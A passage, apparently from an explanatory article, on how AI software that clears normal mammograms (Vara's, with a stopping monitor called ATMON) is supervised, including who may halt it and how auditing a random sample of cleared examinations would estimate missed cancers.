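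Someone must also supervise the software as a whole, which is a different job from reading mammograms and one that a good radiologist may not be trained to do. The supervisor has to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable in the programme, recognise when a change in the daily figures is more than chance, and have the authority to stop the software without asking the manufacturer. Vara doesn't explain in its announcements who decides when the software may start clearing images again after ATMON has stopped it.

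A programme could keep sending a random tenth of the cleared examinations to its readers, mixed in with those the software did not clear. In the example, that sample would be 5,000 examinations a year, containing about one cancer. It would take six years to reach the 30,000 that the rule of three requires, so a programme of this size would have to pool its results with other programmes. But its readers would still see ordinary normal mammograms, and they could not assume that the software had flagged every image as suspicious.
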